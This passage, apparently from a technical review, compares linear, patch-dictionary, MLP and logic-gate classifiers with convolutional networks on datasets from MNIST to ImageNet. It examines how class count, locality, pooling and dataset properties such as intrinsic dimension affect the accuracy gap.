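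### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the classes are a random sample from one large population, but real class lists rarely are. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so a photograph of a terrier could easily be confused with far more classes than a photograph of a trolleybus could.

It also assumes that adding a class does not change the scores of the existing ones. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier meets this condition, because the distance to the closest stored image of a car doesn't depend on which other classes are present. Most of the classifiers in the accuracy gap comparisons don't meet it. Zheng and colleagues list decision trees, multilayer neural networks and multinomial logistic regression, a common way to train linear templates, as methods that violate it.

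A small set of classes also makes u hard to estimate. With 20 classes, an image with a u of 0.99 has an 83% chance of beating all 19 rivals, and an image with a u of 0.9999 has a 99.8% chance. Most images of both kinds would beat every rival, so a test this small can hardly distinguish them.

### From 100 to 400 Telugu characters

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on printed characters from Telugu, an Indian script with over 400 character shapes. They trained two linear models and a convolutional network on 100 of the characters and then on 400, with 50 training images per character each time.

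| Classifier | 100 classes (%) | 400 classes (%) | Gap at 100 (points) | Gap at 400 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.9 | 71.1 | 14.2 | 27.5 |
| Linear support vector machine | 75.8 | 54.5 | 23.3 | 44.1 |
| Convolutional network | 99.1 | 98.6 | | |

Both gaps nearly double when the number of classes quadruples. They also grow in log-odds, from 2.95 to 3.36 for logistic regression and from 3.54 to 4.07 for the support vector machine. The convolutional network may have had an extra advantage because the total number of training images rose from 5,000 to 20,000. Its filters can learn from all of them, while a template for one character gains much less from images of the others.

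The comparison is unusually direct evidence that more classes can widen the accuracy gap between linear and convolutional classifiers. However, it uses only one random choice of 100 characters, and the paper does not say whether the linear models received raw pixels.

The team's extrapolation method, which uses the smaller set to estimate how u varies, was fairly accurate over this range, even though none of the three classifiers meets its assumptions. From the results on 100 characters, it predicted that accuracy on 400 characters would be 72.1% for logistic regression, 59.7% for the support vector machine and 98.4% for the convolutional network. From only 20 characters, it predicted 88.2% for logistic regression, which was 17 points too high.

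### Logic gates with up to 2,000 classes

A logic-gate network divides its output gates among the classes, so each class gets fewer gates as the number of classes grows. Researchers had suspected that this would make large class counts impractical. Brändle and colleagues tested this on artificial images, merged character datasets and ImageNet.

Each artificial image had 784 pixels that were either 0 or 1. For each class, the team picked between 5 and 40 pixels and gave them fixed values in every image of that class. The other pixels were random. Each class had 600 images, regardless of the number of classes.

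A three-layer MLP with 512 units per layer stayed above 86% accuracy up to 100 classes, then fell to about 50% at 1,000 to 2,000 classes. A gate network with 256,000 gates per layer was more accurate than the MLP even at 2,000 classes, where each class had only 32 output gates. Changing the size of the output layer made no significant difference, so having few output gates per class was apparently not the main obstacle.

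The gate networks' accuracy also dropped sharply after a few hundred classes. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because 2,000 classes give an image many more chances to match one by accident. A random image matches a class with five fixed pixels once in 32 times, but a class with 40 fixed pixels only about once in a trillion.

These patterns are close to ideal for a pixel-level classifier because the pixels that identify a class never move and the background is independent noise. According to Brändle and colleagues, the classes are also linearly separable, so the MLP's 50% probably reflects how it was trained as much as the difficulty of the task. The experiment shows that a gate network can handle many classes, but only when the images of each class share the same pixels.

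### Merging the character datasets

For a more realistic test, the team merged EMNIST Balanced, Kuzushiji-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into a 67-class dataset. The table gives test accuracies on black-and-white pixels for this dataset and smaller selections of classes.

| Classes | MLP (%) | Gates, temperature 10 (%) | Gates, best temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
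| 11 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| 27 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| 67 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

The gate network and the MLP never differ in accuracy by much more than a point if the temperature is right. A bad temperature lowers accuracy more than the extra classes do. At 67 classes, accuracy is 83.4% with a temperature of 10, but 56.8% with a temperature of 1 and 62.1% with a temperature of 100. Lower temperatures work better with more classes because each class has fewer gates, so the class totals differ by less.

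Most of the fall from 99% to 83% seems to come from which classes the team added, rather than how many. On EMNIST Balanced, with 47 classes, the gate network scores only 80.3%, so adding 20 classes of clothes and Japanese characters raised its accuracy. Its separate scores on the three datasets average 83.6%, weighted by the number of test images. Choosing among all 67 classes at once therefore barely lowers its accuracy, presumably because it rarely confuses classes from different datasets.

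### Photographs from ImageNet

Brändle and colleagues suggest two reasons why no gate network matched the MLP beyond 100 classes of 32 × 32 ImageNet photographs. The first is that photographs of one class vary much more than the artificial patterns do. The second is that each output gate depends on at most 64 input bits, which is about 8% of an artificial image but only 0.7% of the 9,216 bits that represent a photograph. Every unit in the MLP's first layer receives the whole photograph.

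The 64-bit limit can't be the whole explanation, because a gate network was as accurate as an MLP on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which also have 9,216 bits. The limit also applies to each output gate, not to a class as a whole. With 256,000 output gates and 1,000 classes, each class has 256 gates with up to 64 input bits each, enough to cover most of the photograph. But a sum of these gates can't express a pattern that depends jointly on hundreds of bits, and such patterns may matter more when there are many similar classes to tell apart.

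Deeper networks would let each gate use more pixels, but they are harder to train because the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. No one has reported results that separate the effect of this limit from that of the variation within each class.

### Digits and letters

The versions of EMNIST have the same image size, background and preparation but different lists of classes. Cohen and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units on each version.

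| EMNIST version | Classes | Training images | Linear (%) | Network (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same size as MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 85.1 | 97.5 | 12.4 |
| Digits, larger set | 10 | 240,000 | 84.7 | 97.2 | 12.5 |
| Balanced | 47 | 112,800 | 50.9 | 78.0 | 27.1 |
| Merged, uneven classes | 47 | 697,932 | 50.5 | 80.9 | 30.4 |
| All characters, uneven classes | 62 | 697,932 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 25.8 |

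The gap in percentage points more than doubles from the smaller digit set to the Balanced set, although in log-odds it falls from 1.92 to 1.23. The network is a weak point of comparison because the weights into its hidden layer are random. A committee of seven deep networks reached the equivalent of 91.8% on a similar 47-class version, and measured against that, the gap would be about 41 points.

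The Balanced set has 2,400 training images per class, and the smaller digit set has 6,000. This difference probably explains little of the linear classifier's 34-point fall, because its accuracy did not improve with four times as many training digits or with six times as many training characters in the 47 merged classes. The second comparison is less reliable because those classes are uneven in size.

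The number of classes does not explain the whole fall either. On a version with 26 letters and no digits, the linear classifier scored only 55.8%, about five points more than with 47 classes. That version merges the capital and small forms of each letter into one class, which lowers the class count but can increase the variation within each class, since one template has to fit both "A" and "a".

### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

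The flat gate network's accuracy gap to ResNet-18 is about 11 points larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes but a tenth as many training images of each, so this increase combines the effects of more classes and fewer examples per class.

Both models did better on CIFAR-100 than the smooth-spread formula predicts from their results on CIFAR-10. It predicts 8.6% for the gate network, which reached 22.5%, and 55.5% for ResNet-18, which reached 75.6%. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100's classes are more varied, so many of the added classes look nothing like the object in the photograph. Another possible reason is that some photographs are much easier to classify than the smooth spread allows.

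If models did worse on CIFAR-100 because it has fewer photographs per class, extra images should help more there than on CIFAR-10. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the accuracy of Bachmann and colleagues' MLP by 26 points on CIFAR-100 and 16 on CIFAR-10. But the gains in log-odds were about the same, at 1.2 and 1.3, so this comparison does not show whether the shortage mattered. Training on CIFAR-10 with only 500 photographs per class would test this more directly.

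Altıntaş and colleagues trained the same design of four-layer MLP on both CIFAR datasets and on the larger photographs of Tiny ImageNet, with the same training settings:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | MLP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 27.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 8.3 |

Multiplying the number of classes by ten only halved the MLP's accuracy, even though there were far fewer photographs per class. The next step only doubled the number of classes, yet accuracy fell by more than two-thirds. The photographs and the choice of classes must therefore matter a great deal, and the number of classes alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

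### Ten thousand categories

In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) trained classifiers on half of a set of 9 million ImageNet photographs in 10,184 categories and tested them on the other half. The classifiers received hand-designed summaries of each photograph, such as counts of different kinds of local edge pattern, instead of raw pixels.

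The best method's accuracy fell from 34% with 200 random categories to 6.4% with all 10,184. The accuracy of random guessing fell proportionally much more, from 0.5% to 0.01%, and the smooth-spread formula predicts a fall to about 1% for the best method. Deng and colleagues suggest that only a few wrong categories are easily confused with the right one. For example, a classifier is more likely to mistake a German shepherd for a husky than for a dishrag.

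The ranking of simple methods also changed. With 200 categories, linear classifiers were about ten points more accurate than nearest neighbours on the same kind of edge counts, but with more than 7,000 categories, nearest neighbours were ahead by about half a point, or 11% to 16% in relative terms. A linear classifier's lead may therefore disappear as the number of classes grows.

The linear classifiers failed even though most still ranked photographs of their own category above other photographs about as well with thousands of categories as with 200. Each one learned to separate a single category from all the rest, but the final label depends on comparing scores between classifiers. If the "cat" classifier gives every photograph a score that is slightly too high, it still ranks cats above dogs, but some photographs from other categories are also labeled "cat". With thousands of classifiers,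 at least one is likely to produce a false alarm.

### Similar classes

Under the formula, a few lookalike classes can lower accuracy more than hundreds of dissimilar ones. Suppose the correct class outscores each of nine lookalikes with probability 0.9 and each of 990 dissimilar classes with probability 0.9999. The chance of a correct label is then 0.9⁹ × 0.9999⁹⁹⁰, or 35%. Removing all 990 dissimilar classes would raise it only to 39%, while removing the nine lookalikes would raise it to 91%.

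Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. Their classifiers were more than three times as accurate on 200 random categories as on 134 kinds of fungus, although the fungus set had fewer labels. The team measured similarity with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings. Two categories are close if their branches meet low in the tree, as "sailboat" and "catamaran" do. Accuracy was lower on sets of closer categories, and the order of difficulty was the same for all four methods.

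Similar classes make recognition harder, but they do not always widen the accuracy gap. The last two EMNIST versions in the table contain the same images and differ only in whether look-alike capital and lowercase letters, such as "C" and "c", share a label. Giving them separate labels lowers the network's accuracy by 3.3 points and raises the linear classifier's by 1.3, so the gap shrinks from 30.4 to 25.8 points.

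Part of the reason is that preparing the images removed the information needed to tell these letters apart. Cohen and colleagues enlarged every character to fill the frame, which helps templates by aligning the strokes but makes a small "c" as large as a capital "C". Even a better network cannot recover that size difference. Photographs of dogs, however, still show the fur and ear shape that distinguish breeds. A convolutional network can find such details wherever they appear, so similar classes of this kind could widen the gap, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

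## What changes when a simple classifier sees local patches

If templates fail on photographs mainly because each weight is tied to one pixel position, a simple classifier should improve greatly once it can recognize a small pattern anywhere in the image. Researchers have tested this by cutting images into small patches, counting the patterns that appear, and giving the counts to a linear classifier.

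The five-pixel ring shows why this can work. No template can separate 11000 from 10100 in all five positions, and the best one got seven of the ten images right. A program can instead slide a two-pixel window around the ring and count how often the window contains 11. The count is 1 for the first pattern and 0 for the second in every position, so a threshold of 0.5 labels all ten images correctly.

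The count works because each window either contains 11 or does not. If the program took a weighted sum of the two pixels in each window, adding the results would give a weighted sum of all the pixels, which is a template. Patch methods therefore add both locality and a nonlinear step to the linear classifier, and either could cause an improvement.

### Clustering the patches

In 2011, the best published result on CIFAR-10 came from a very simple patch method by Coates, Lee and Ng, in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. It has six steps:

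1. Cut patches of 6 × 6 pixels from random places in the training images. A colour patch has 108 values.
2. Subtract each patch's average value and divide by its standard deviation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast. Then "whiten" the patches, which means rescaling them so that their values are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount.
3. Group the patches into K clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each patch to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. It does not use the labels.
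4. Take the patch at every position in a new image, 27 × 27 = 729 in total, and record its similarity to each cluster centre.
5. Divide the image into four quadrants and add up the similarities in each, which gives 4K numbers.
6. Train a linear classifier on these numbers.

A patch's similarity to a centre is its average distance to all the centres minus its distance to that centre, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if a patch is at distances 2, 5, 8 and 9 from four centres, the average is 6 and the similarities are 4, 1, 0 and 0.

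The method reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 clusters and 77.9% with 1,600, compared with 37.3% for a classifier on raw pixels. Coates and colleagues took the 37.3% figure from Krizhevsky's master's thesis, and it is a little below the 41.0% in the main comparison.

The method also reached 97.0% on the plain version of NORB, the photographs of green toys. The convolutional network of 2004 had scored 93.4% on these images and the linear classifier 69.8%. The toys are centred, so patches must help with more than shifts of the whole object. When a toy truck turns, its wheels and edges move to new pixels, and a patch method can still detect them. Coates and colleagues did not test the cluttered version.

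Local filters are not enough without pooling, which adds up results over a region. The V1-like classifier of Pinto and colleagues had local filters, but it kept 900 separate positions for each one and failed when the objects' position and pose varied widely. Coates and colleagues pooled over just four quadrants of the image. A small shift leaves most patterns in the same quadrant, so the totals barely change.

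Accuracy also depends on how densely the program samples the image. On CIFAR-10, taking a patch at every second position instead of every position lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and taking one at every fourth position lowered it by at least 5. Larger patches of 12 × 12 pixels did no better than small ones.

### Random patches and random noise

Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) simplified the method further and made it more accurate in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. They skipped the clustering and used randomly chosen training patches as the dictionary. For each patch in an image, their program finds the closest 40% of dictionary entries and records a 1 for these and a 0 for the rest. It then averages these values over regions of the image and passes the averages to a linear classifier.

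This method scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 dictionary patches and 86.7% with 60,000. Replacing the zeros and ones with graded similarities raised accuracy to 86.9%. Training used flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, which added about 2 points.

Accuracy depends only partly on what the dictionary contains. When Thiry and colleagues filled it with random noise instead of image patches, accuracy fell by 8.1 points to 78.6%, still nearly twice that of a linear classifier on pixels. Using patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Optimizing a dictionary of 2,048 patches together with the classifier did not improve accuracy. Most of the gain therefore comes from comparing patches at every position and pooling the results, and little of it depends on finding features specific to cats or ships.

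Small patches also avoid a problem with whole photographs, which have too many possible views for nearest neighbours to work. A 6 × 6 patch of a car usually contains little more than an edge, a corner or a smooth surface. Thiry and colleagues estimated that the patches' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, was only about a tenth of the number of values in a patch, even after whitening.

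### Networks that ignore neighbouring pixels

An MLP has nonlinear steps but no information about which pixels are neighbours, so comparing it with a linear classifier can show how much accuracy nonlinearity alone adds. The MLPs of Altıntaş and colleagues, trained without altered copies of the images, reached 58.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 18 points above the linear classifier.

A different training method can raise accuracy further. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) alternates ordinary hidden layers with narrower layers that compute only weighted sums. In an ordinary layer, many units output zero for a given image, so training on that image doesn't change their weights. Adding the narrower layers lets each image change more of the weights. One such network reached 56.8%. Another, whose layers first learned to reproduce their inputs, reached 65.8%, and deeper versions did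 better.

Nonlinearity alone can close at least 47% of the 52-point accuracy gap between the linear classifier and ResNet-18, and the best patch method closes 88%. If we subtract nonlinearity's share first, locality can account for at most 21 points of the patch method's gain, or about 40% of the gap.

Training an MLP on altered copies of images does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Shifting or rotating an image requires knowing where each pixel is, so the copies give the MLP indirect information about neighbouring pixels. *How far can we go without convolution* makes this point about its own most accurate network, which was trained on flipped, rotated and shifted images. The same applies to the MLP of Bachmann and colleagues that reached 75.4%.

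In principle, an MLP could match any convolutional network. According to the 2015 paper, we can always expand a trained convolutional network into a fully connected one with the same accuracy by writing out a separate copy of each filter for every position. An MLP has difficulty learning those copies from 50,000 photographs because it doesn't share weights between positions.

### Logic gates that slide across the image

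Logic-gate networks allow a more direct test of locality, because both the flat and the convolutional versions are nonlinear. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen and four co-authors replaced the filters of a convolutional network with small trees of gates. A three-level tree takes eight bits from a 3 × 3 window and combines them in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one, to produce a single bit. The network applies the same seven gates across the whole image. As in a flat network, training chooses the gates but not their wiring.

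After each set of trees, an OR gate pools every 2 × 2 block of outputs into one bit, which is 1 if the tree's pattern occurs anywhere in the block. On the five-pixel ring, a sliding AND gate followed by an OR over all positions would return 1 for every rotation of 11000 and 0 for every rotation of 10100. The CIFAR-10 network repeats these two steps four times, reducing the image from 32 × 32 positions to 2 × 2. It ends with ordinary randomly wired layers and a count of 1s for each class.

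Brändle and colleagues trained both versions on the same bits. The next table compares them at the best temperature for each. The reference accuracies are the best published as of 2022 for the three greyscale datasets and those of ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | Flat gates (%) | Convolutional gates (%) | Gain (points) | Reference (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
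| MNIST | 98.3 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 99.9 | 45% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 | 99.2 | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.8 | 87.4 | 5.6 | 96.9 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.7 | 65.2 | 10.5 | 93.2 | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 8.1 | 75.6 | 15% |

Using local patches adds less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST and more than ten on CIFAR-10, as we would expect if centring the digits had already removed much of the variation in their position. But it closes a smaller share of the accuracy gap on the CIFAR datasets than on MNIST. If we measured the gap against LeNet 5, a more ordinary reference than the record holder, local patches would close 91% of it on MNIST.

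The convolutional networks were also larger. Brändle and colleagues used a design with about 3 million gates for CIFAR-10, while their flat network had 384,000, so the 10.5-point gain is not purely an effect of locality. The accuracies in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* allow comparisons at more similar sizes:

| CIFAR-10 network | Gates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, medium | 0.51 million | 57.4 |
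| Convolutional, small | 0.40 million | 60.4 |
| Flat, largest | 5.12 million | 62.1 |
| Convolutional, medium | 3.08 million | 71.0 |
| Convolutional, largest | 61.0 million | 86.3 |

The small convolutional network is 3 points more accurate than a slightly larger flat one, and the medium one is 9 points more accurate than a larger flat one. The 9-point gain is 29% of the gap between the largest flat network and ResNet-18, close to the 27% from Brändle and colleagues.

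The largest network's 86.3% accuracy depends on more than locality. The network has twelve times as many gates as the largest flat network, receives finer brightness levels, and starts with fixed detectors for edges and curves. It also uses a new starting point for training, in which each gate mostly passes on one of its inputs unchanged, so that information and training signals are not lost in a deep network. In a network with 28.9 million gates, removing this starting point lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 76.2%, while removing the OR pooling lowered it only to 81.5%. Better training therefore accounts for part of the improvement over the older flat networks.

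### Results from 2026

On MNIST, gate networks no longer need locality to match LeNet 5. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) uses training to select which bits each gate receives, instead of assigning them at random. This raises the accuracy of a flat network with 384,000 gates from 98.8% to 99.1%. A convolutional network with random wiring and 740,000 gates reaches 99.0% in the same comparison. Combining learned wiring with convolution gives 99.35% with 520,000 gates.

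That convolutional design uses a single gate per kernel, so each kernel depends on only two bits of its window, and the choice of those bits matters a lot. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) uses both this design and the seven-gate trees in its CIFAR-10 experiments.

In the latest results, from October 2026, Park, Lee and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 accuracy soon levels off as a convolutional gate network gets more kernels (*Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*). They suspected that many added kernels were near-copies of others, so they compared the gates at matching places in each pair of kernel trees. Two seven-gate trees can differ in up to 28 truth-table entries. The average difference fell from 3.05 with 128 kernels in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. This measure ignores the wiring, so two trees with identical gates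 may still respond to different patterns.

One remedy is to divide the kernels into groups and add a small gate network that chooses a group for each image. In the most efficient version, the choice affects only the first level of each tree. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.3%. A random, untrained selector reached 69.4%, so about half of the gain came from learning which group to choose.

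Park and colleagues also report 99.1% on MNIST, 77.0% on SVHN and 13.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The SVHN result is far above the linear classifier's 24.7% but 20 points below ResNet-18's. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 is ahead by 30 points without altered copies of the training images and by 56 with them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that gate networks remain less accurate than convolutional networks.

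Their CIFAR-100 result of 62.5% is hard to reconcile with the others. It is twice what Brändle and colleagues reached and only 8 points below the new method's accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-18 loses almost 18 points between the two datasets. The CIFAR-100 network received finer brightness levels and fixed edge detectors, which may explain part of the difference. Until another team reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that locality closes most of the gap on CIFAR-100.

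### What remains on ImageNet

Thiry and colleagues also applied their patch method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 2,048 dictionary patches and a linear classifier, it scored 33.2% on photographs of 64 × 64 pixels and 36.0% at 128 × 128. The best network of Chrabaszcz and colleagues scored 67.7% at 64 × 64, leaving a gap of about 34 points.

The next table shows how much of the accuracy gap between a linear pixel classifier and a convolutional network closes when a classifier uses both local patterns and a nonlinear step. The SVHN row uses the gate network of Park and colleagues, and the other rows use patch dictionaries.

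| Dataset | Linear, pixels (%) | With local patterns (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORB, plain | 69.8 | 97.0 | 93.4 | All |
| SVHN | 24.7 | 77.0 | 97.3 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.0 | 86.9 | 93.2 | 88% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Unknown | 33.2 | 67.7 | At most 49% |

Patches close at most 49% of the gap on ImageNet. The accuracy of a pixel template there is unknown, so this figure assumes that the template only matches random guessing, at 0.1%. Patches would close less of the gap if the template did better.

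Thiry and colleagues kept the ImageNet dictionary small to save computation, which explains some of the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, a dictionary of about 2,000 patches gave 82.5% accuracy, roughly 4 points less than one with 60,000. But even with the smaller dictionary, the method is only 11 points behind ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 34 points behind the network on ImageNet. In log-odds, these gaps are 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and 1.44 on ImageNet.

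Another part of the shortfall comes from how the method describes each patch. Adding one hidden layer after the patch comparison raised ImageNet accuracy from 33.2% to 39.4%, and top-five accuracy, the share of photographs with the right label among the top five guesses, from 54.3% to 62.1%. Thiry and colleagues compare this with BagNet, which passes small patches through 50 layers and reaches 70.0% top-five accuracy. BagNet's patches cover an even smaller part of the scene, at 9 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph. A better description of small patches can therefore raise accuracy without any information about how distant parts fit together.

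### Whether patch classifiers are still transparent

The patch methods of Coates and Thiry are transparent pixel-level classifiers, at least in the weaker sense of the definition. They start from raw pixels, and every later step is a distance, a comparison or a sum. The dictionary is a collection of small pictures that anyone can look at. If we count these methods as transparent, the CIFAR-10 gap shrinks from 52 points to 6. Most of the original gap then comes from fixed pixel positions and purely linear scoring, and little of it from transparency itself.

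We can also break down a patch classifier's decisions exactly. In the method of Coates and colleagues, each class score is a sum over patches, so a program can colour every part of a photograph by how much it raised or lowered the score for "ship". Patches on the edge of the ship mix object and background, but they are only 6 pixels wide, so they blur the boundary between them only slightly.

It is harder to explain why a particular patch raised the score. With 4,000 clusters, a typical patch has some similarity to about half of them, so its contribution is the sum of about 2,000 weighted similarities. Coates and colleagues also tested a version that assigns each patch only to its nearest cluster. This permits a much simpler explanation, such as that the patch looks like a particular picture, which counts in favour of "ship". With 1,600 clusters, this version scored 68.6%, which is 9.3 points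 below the 77.9% scored without this restriction.

Convolutional gate networks are transparent only in the sense that they can be written down. Checking the 61 million gates of the largest CIFAR-10 network at one per second would take almost two years, although many are copies of the same tree at different positions. The score also can't be divided exactly between parts of the image, because OR pooling keeps a bit at 1 if any one of several patches contains the pattern. Thiry and colleagues describe deep stacks of patch encoders as difficult to interpret, and a gate network with 23 layers of logic has the same problem.

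## Which dataset properties best predict the gap

A dataset can be hard for every classifier and still have no accuracy gap. In *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment*, Branchaud-Charron, Achkar and Jodoin (2019) made MNIST harder by moving random images between classes. When they mixed all ten classes this way, AlexNet's error rate rose from 1% to 91%. No classifier can do better than guessing on such labels, so a linear template would do about as well as AlexNet.

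Most published measures of dataset difficulty are designed to predict how accurate a deep network will be. The gap also depends on the transparent classifier's accuracy, so a measure that predicts difficulty well may predict the gap poorly.

The same study's results allow a rough check. One of the older measures it tested, N3, is usually the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares each image with all the others in the set. Subtracting AlexNet's error rate from N3 on raw pixels gives an approximate nearest-neighbour gap.

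| Dataset | Content | Nearest-neighbour error (%) | AlexNet error (%) | Rough gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |
| notMNIST | Letters in unusual fonts | 13.7 | 5 | 9 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 51.1 | 8 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 64.9 | 18 | 47 |
| STL-10 | Larger photographs | 73.2 | 69 | 4 |
| CompCars | Cars of ten makes | 71.3 | 70 | 1 |

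AlexNet is least accurate on STL-10 and CompCars, but the gap is almost zero on both. These datasets have only about 500 training images per class, and AlexNet seems to need more than that to outperform the transparent classifiers. The gap is largest on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where AlexNet is fairly accurate.

### Fisher's discriminant ratio

Fisher's discriminant ratio measures how well a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel, separates two classes:

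F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the pixel's average values in the two classes, and σ₁² and σ₂² are its variances within them. The ratio is high if the averages are far apart and the pixel varies little within each class.

Random shifts can almost eliminate it. Suppose one class shows the pattern 11000 on the five-pixel ring and the other shows 11100, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 at every pixel. The next table gives the ratio for the third pixel.

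| Position of the pattern | Average and variance, 11000 | Average and variance, 11100 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.01 | 50 |
| Random | 0.4 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.25 | 0.08 |

After the shifts, the third pixel has ink in two of five positions for one class and three of five for the other. The averages move closer together, and the variance within each class becomes 25 times as large. With 11000 and 10100, which have the same amount of ink, the ratio would fall from 50 to 0.

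However, the ratio for one pixel can understate how well a template separates the classes. The sum of all five pixels separates 11000 from 11100 in every position. Its averages are 2 and 3 and each variance is 0.05, so its ratio is 10.

On raw pixels, Branchaud-Charron and colleagues report a ratio of 0.735 for MNIST, 0.244 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for SVHN. Across their six datasets, the ratio's correlation with AlexNet's error rate has a magnitude of only 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is partly because SVHN has the lowest ratio of the six, yet AlexNet classifies 92% of its house numbers correctly.

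For the linear classifier, though, the gap is largest on SVHN and smallest on MNIST, the order Fisher's ratio gives. The ratio could therefore be a useful predictor of the gap, even though it predicts difficulty for deep networks poorly. This is very weak evidence, since a random ordering of three datasets would be right one time in six. Across all six datasets, the ratio's correlation with the nearest-neighbour gap is −0.43, which could easily be chance.

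### Intrinsic dimension

To estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which its images vary locally), Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, measured the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. If Tⱼ is the distance to the jth nearest image, the estimate at one image is

m = 1 / [average of ln(Tₖ / Tⱼ) for j = 1 to k − 1].

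In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so an image's nearest neighbours are all at similar distances. For example, if the three nearest images are at distances 4, 4.5 and 5, the logarithms of the ratios 5/4 and 5/4.5 are 0.22 and 0.11, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of their mean, about 6. With distances of 2, 3.5 and 5, the estimate is about 1.6. For a whole dataset, Pope and colleagues average the mean logarithms over all images before inverting.

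The intrinsic dimension estimates range from 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on k. Even ImageNet's highest estimate of 43 is far below the 150,528 values in each image.

To test whether the dimension affects learning, the team generated pictures of two dog breeds with a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into an image. They limited the dimension by letting only some of the numbers vary. ResNet-18 needed more training images to reach a given error rate as the limit rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the pictures by copying pixels made little difference.

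They also added random scaling, shifts, rotation and shearing, one after another, to images of letters in various fonts. The estimated dimension rose from 1.8 to 6.1, and ResNet-18 generally needed more training images at each step. This links these variations to difficulty, but the team did not train a linear classifier on the same images, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

Intrinsic dimension is a limited predictor of the gap because its formula does not use the labels. Assigning MNIST's labels at random would remove the gap but leave the dimension unchanged. SVHN also has a lower dimension (9 to 19) than CIFAR-10, although the linear classifier's gap is 20 points larger on SVHN. CIFAR-100's dimension (11 to 23) is slightly lower than CIFAR-10's. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) adds a second quantity, label sharpness, which is high if very similar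 images can have different labels. Medical datasets typically have much higher label sharpness than datasets of ordinary photographs, which may explain why networks learn from the two at different rates.

The estimated dimension also depends on the method. Pope and colleagues tried one alternative that gives CIFAR-10 a dimension of 96 and another that ranks MNIST above both CIFAR datasets. They trust their own method more because it was most accurate on generated images whose dimension they could limit.

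Even a very low dimension does not guarantee a small gap. Suppose images have two pixels whose values can be negative. One class contains the points (a, 0) and the other (0, b), where a and b can be any number except zero. Each class is a line of dimension 1. But (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same average as (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no template separates the classes. Squaring the pixels makes them separable, because x₁² − x₂² is positive for the first class and negative for the second.

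*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two classes lie on flat r-dimensional surfaces that meet only at the origin, one layer of random weighted sums followed by squaring very probably makes them linearly separable. The number of units that is enough for this grows roughly as r³ / sin²θ, where θ is the smallest angle between the surfaces, and does not depend on the number of pixels. In this model, r affects how many nonlinear units a classifier needs, but a linear classifier on the raw pixels fails at any r.

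### The cumulative spectral gradient

The cumulative spectral gradient (CSG), introduced by Branchaud-Charron and colleagues, does use the labels. It measures how much the classes overlap, in five steps:

1. Compress each image with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a shorter code. Then reduce the code to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together.
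2. Take 100 images per class and use their three nearest neighbours to estimate how likely an image of class i would be in class j. This gives a table S with one row and one column per class.
3. Give each pair of classes a similarity w between 0 and 1 by comparing their entries in S. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap.
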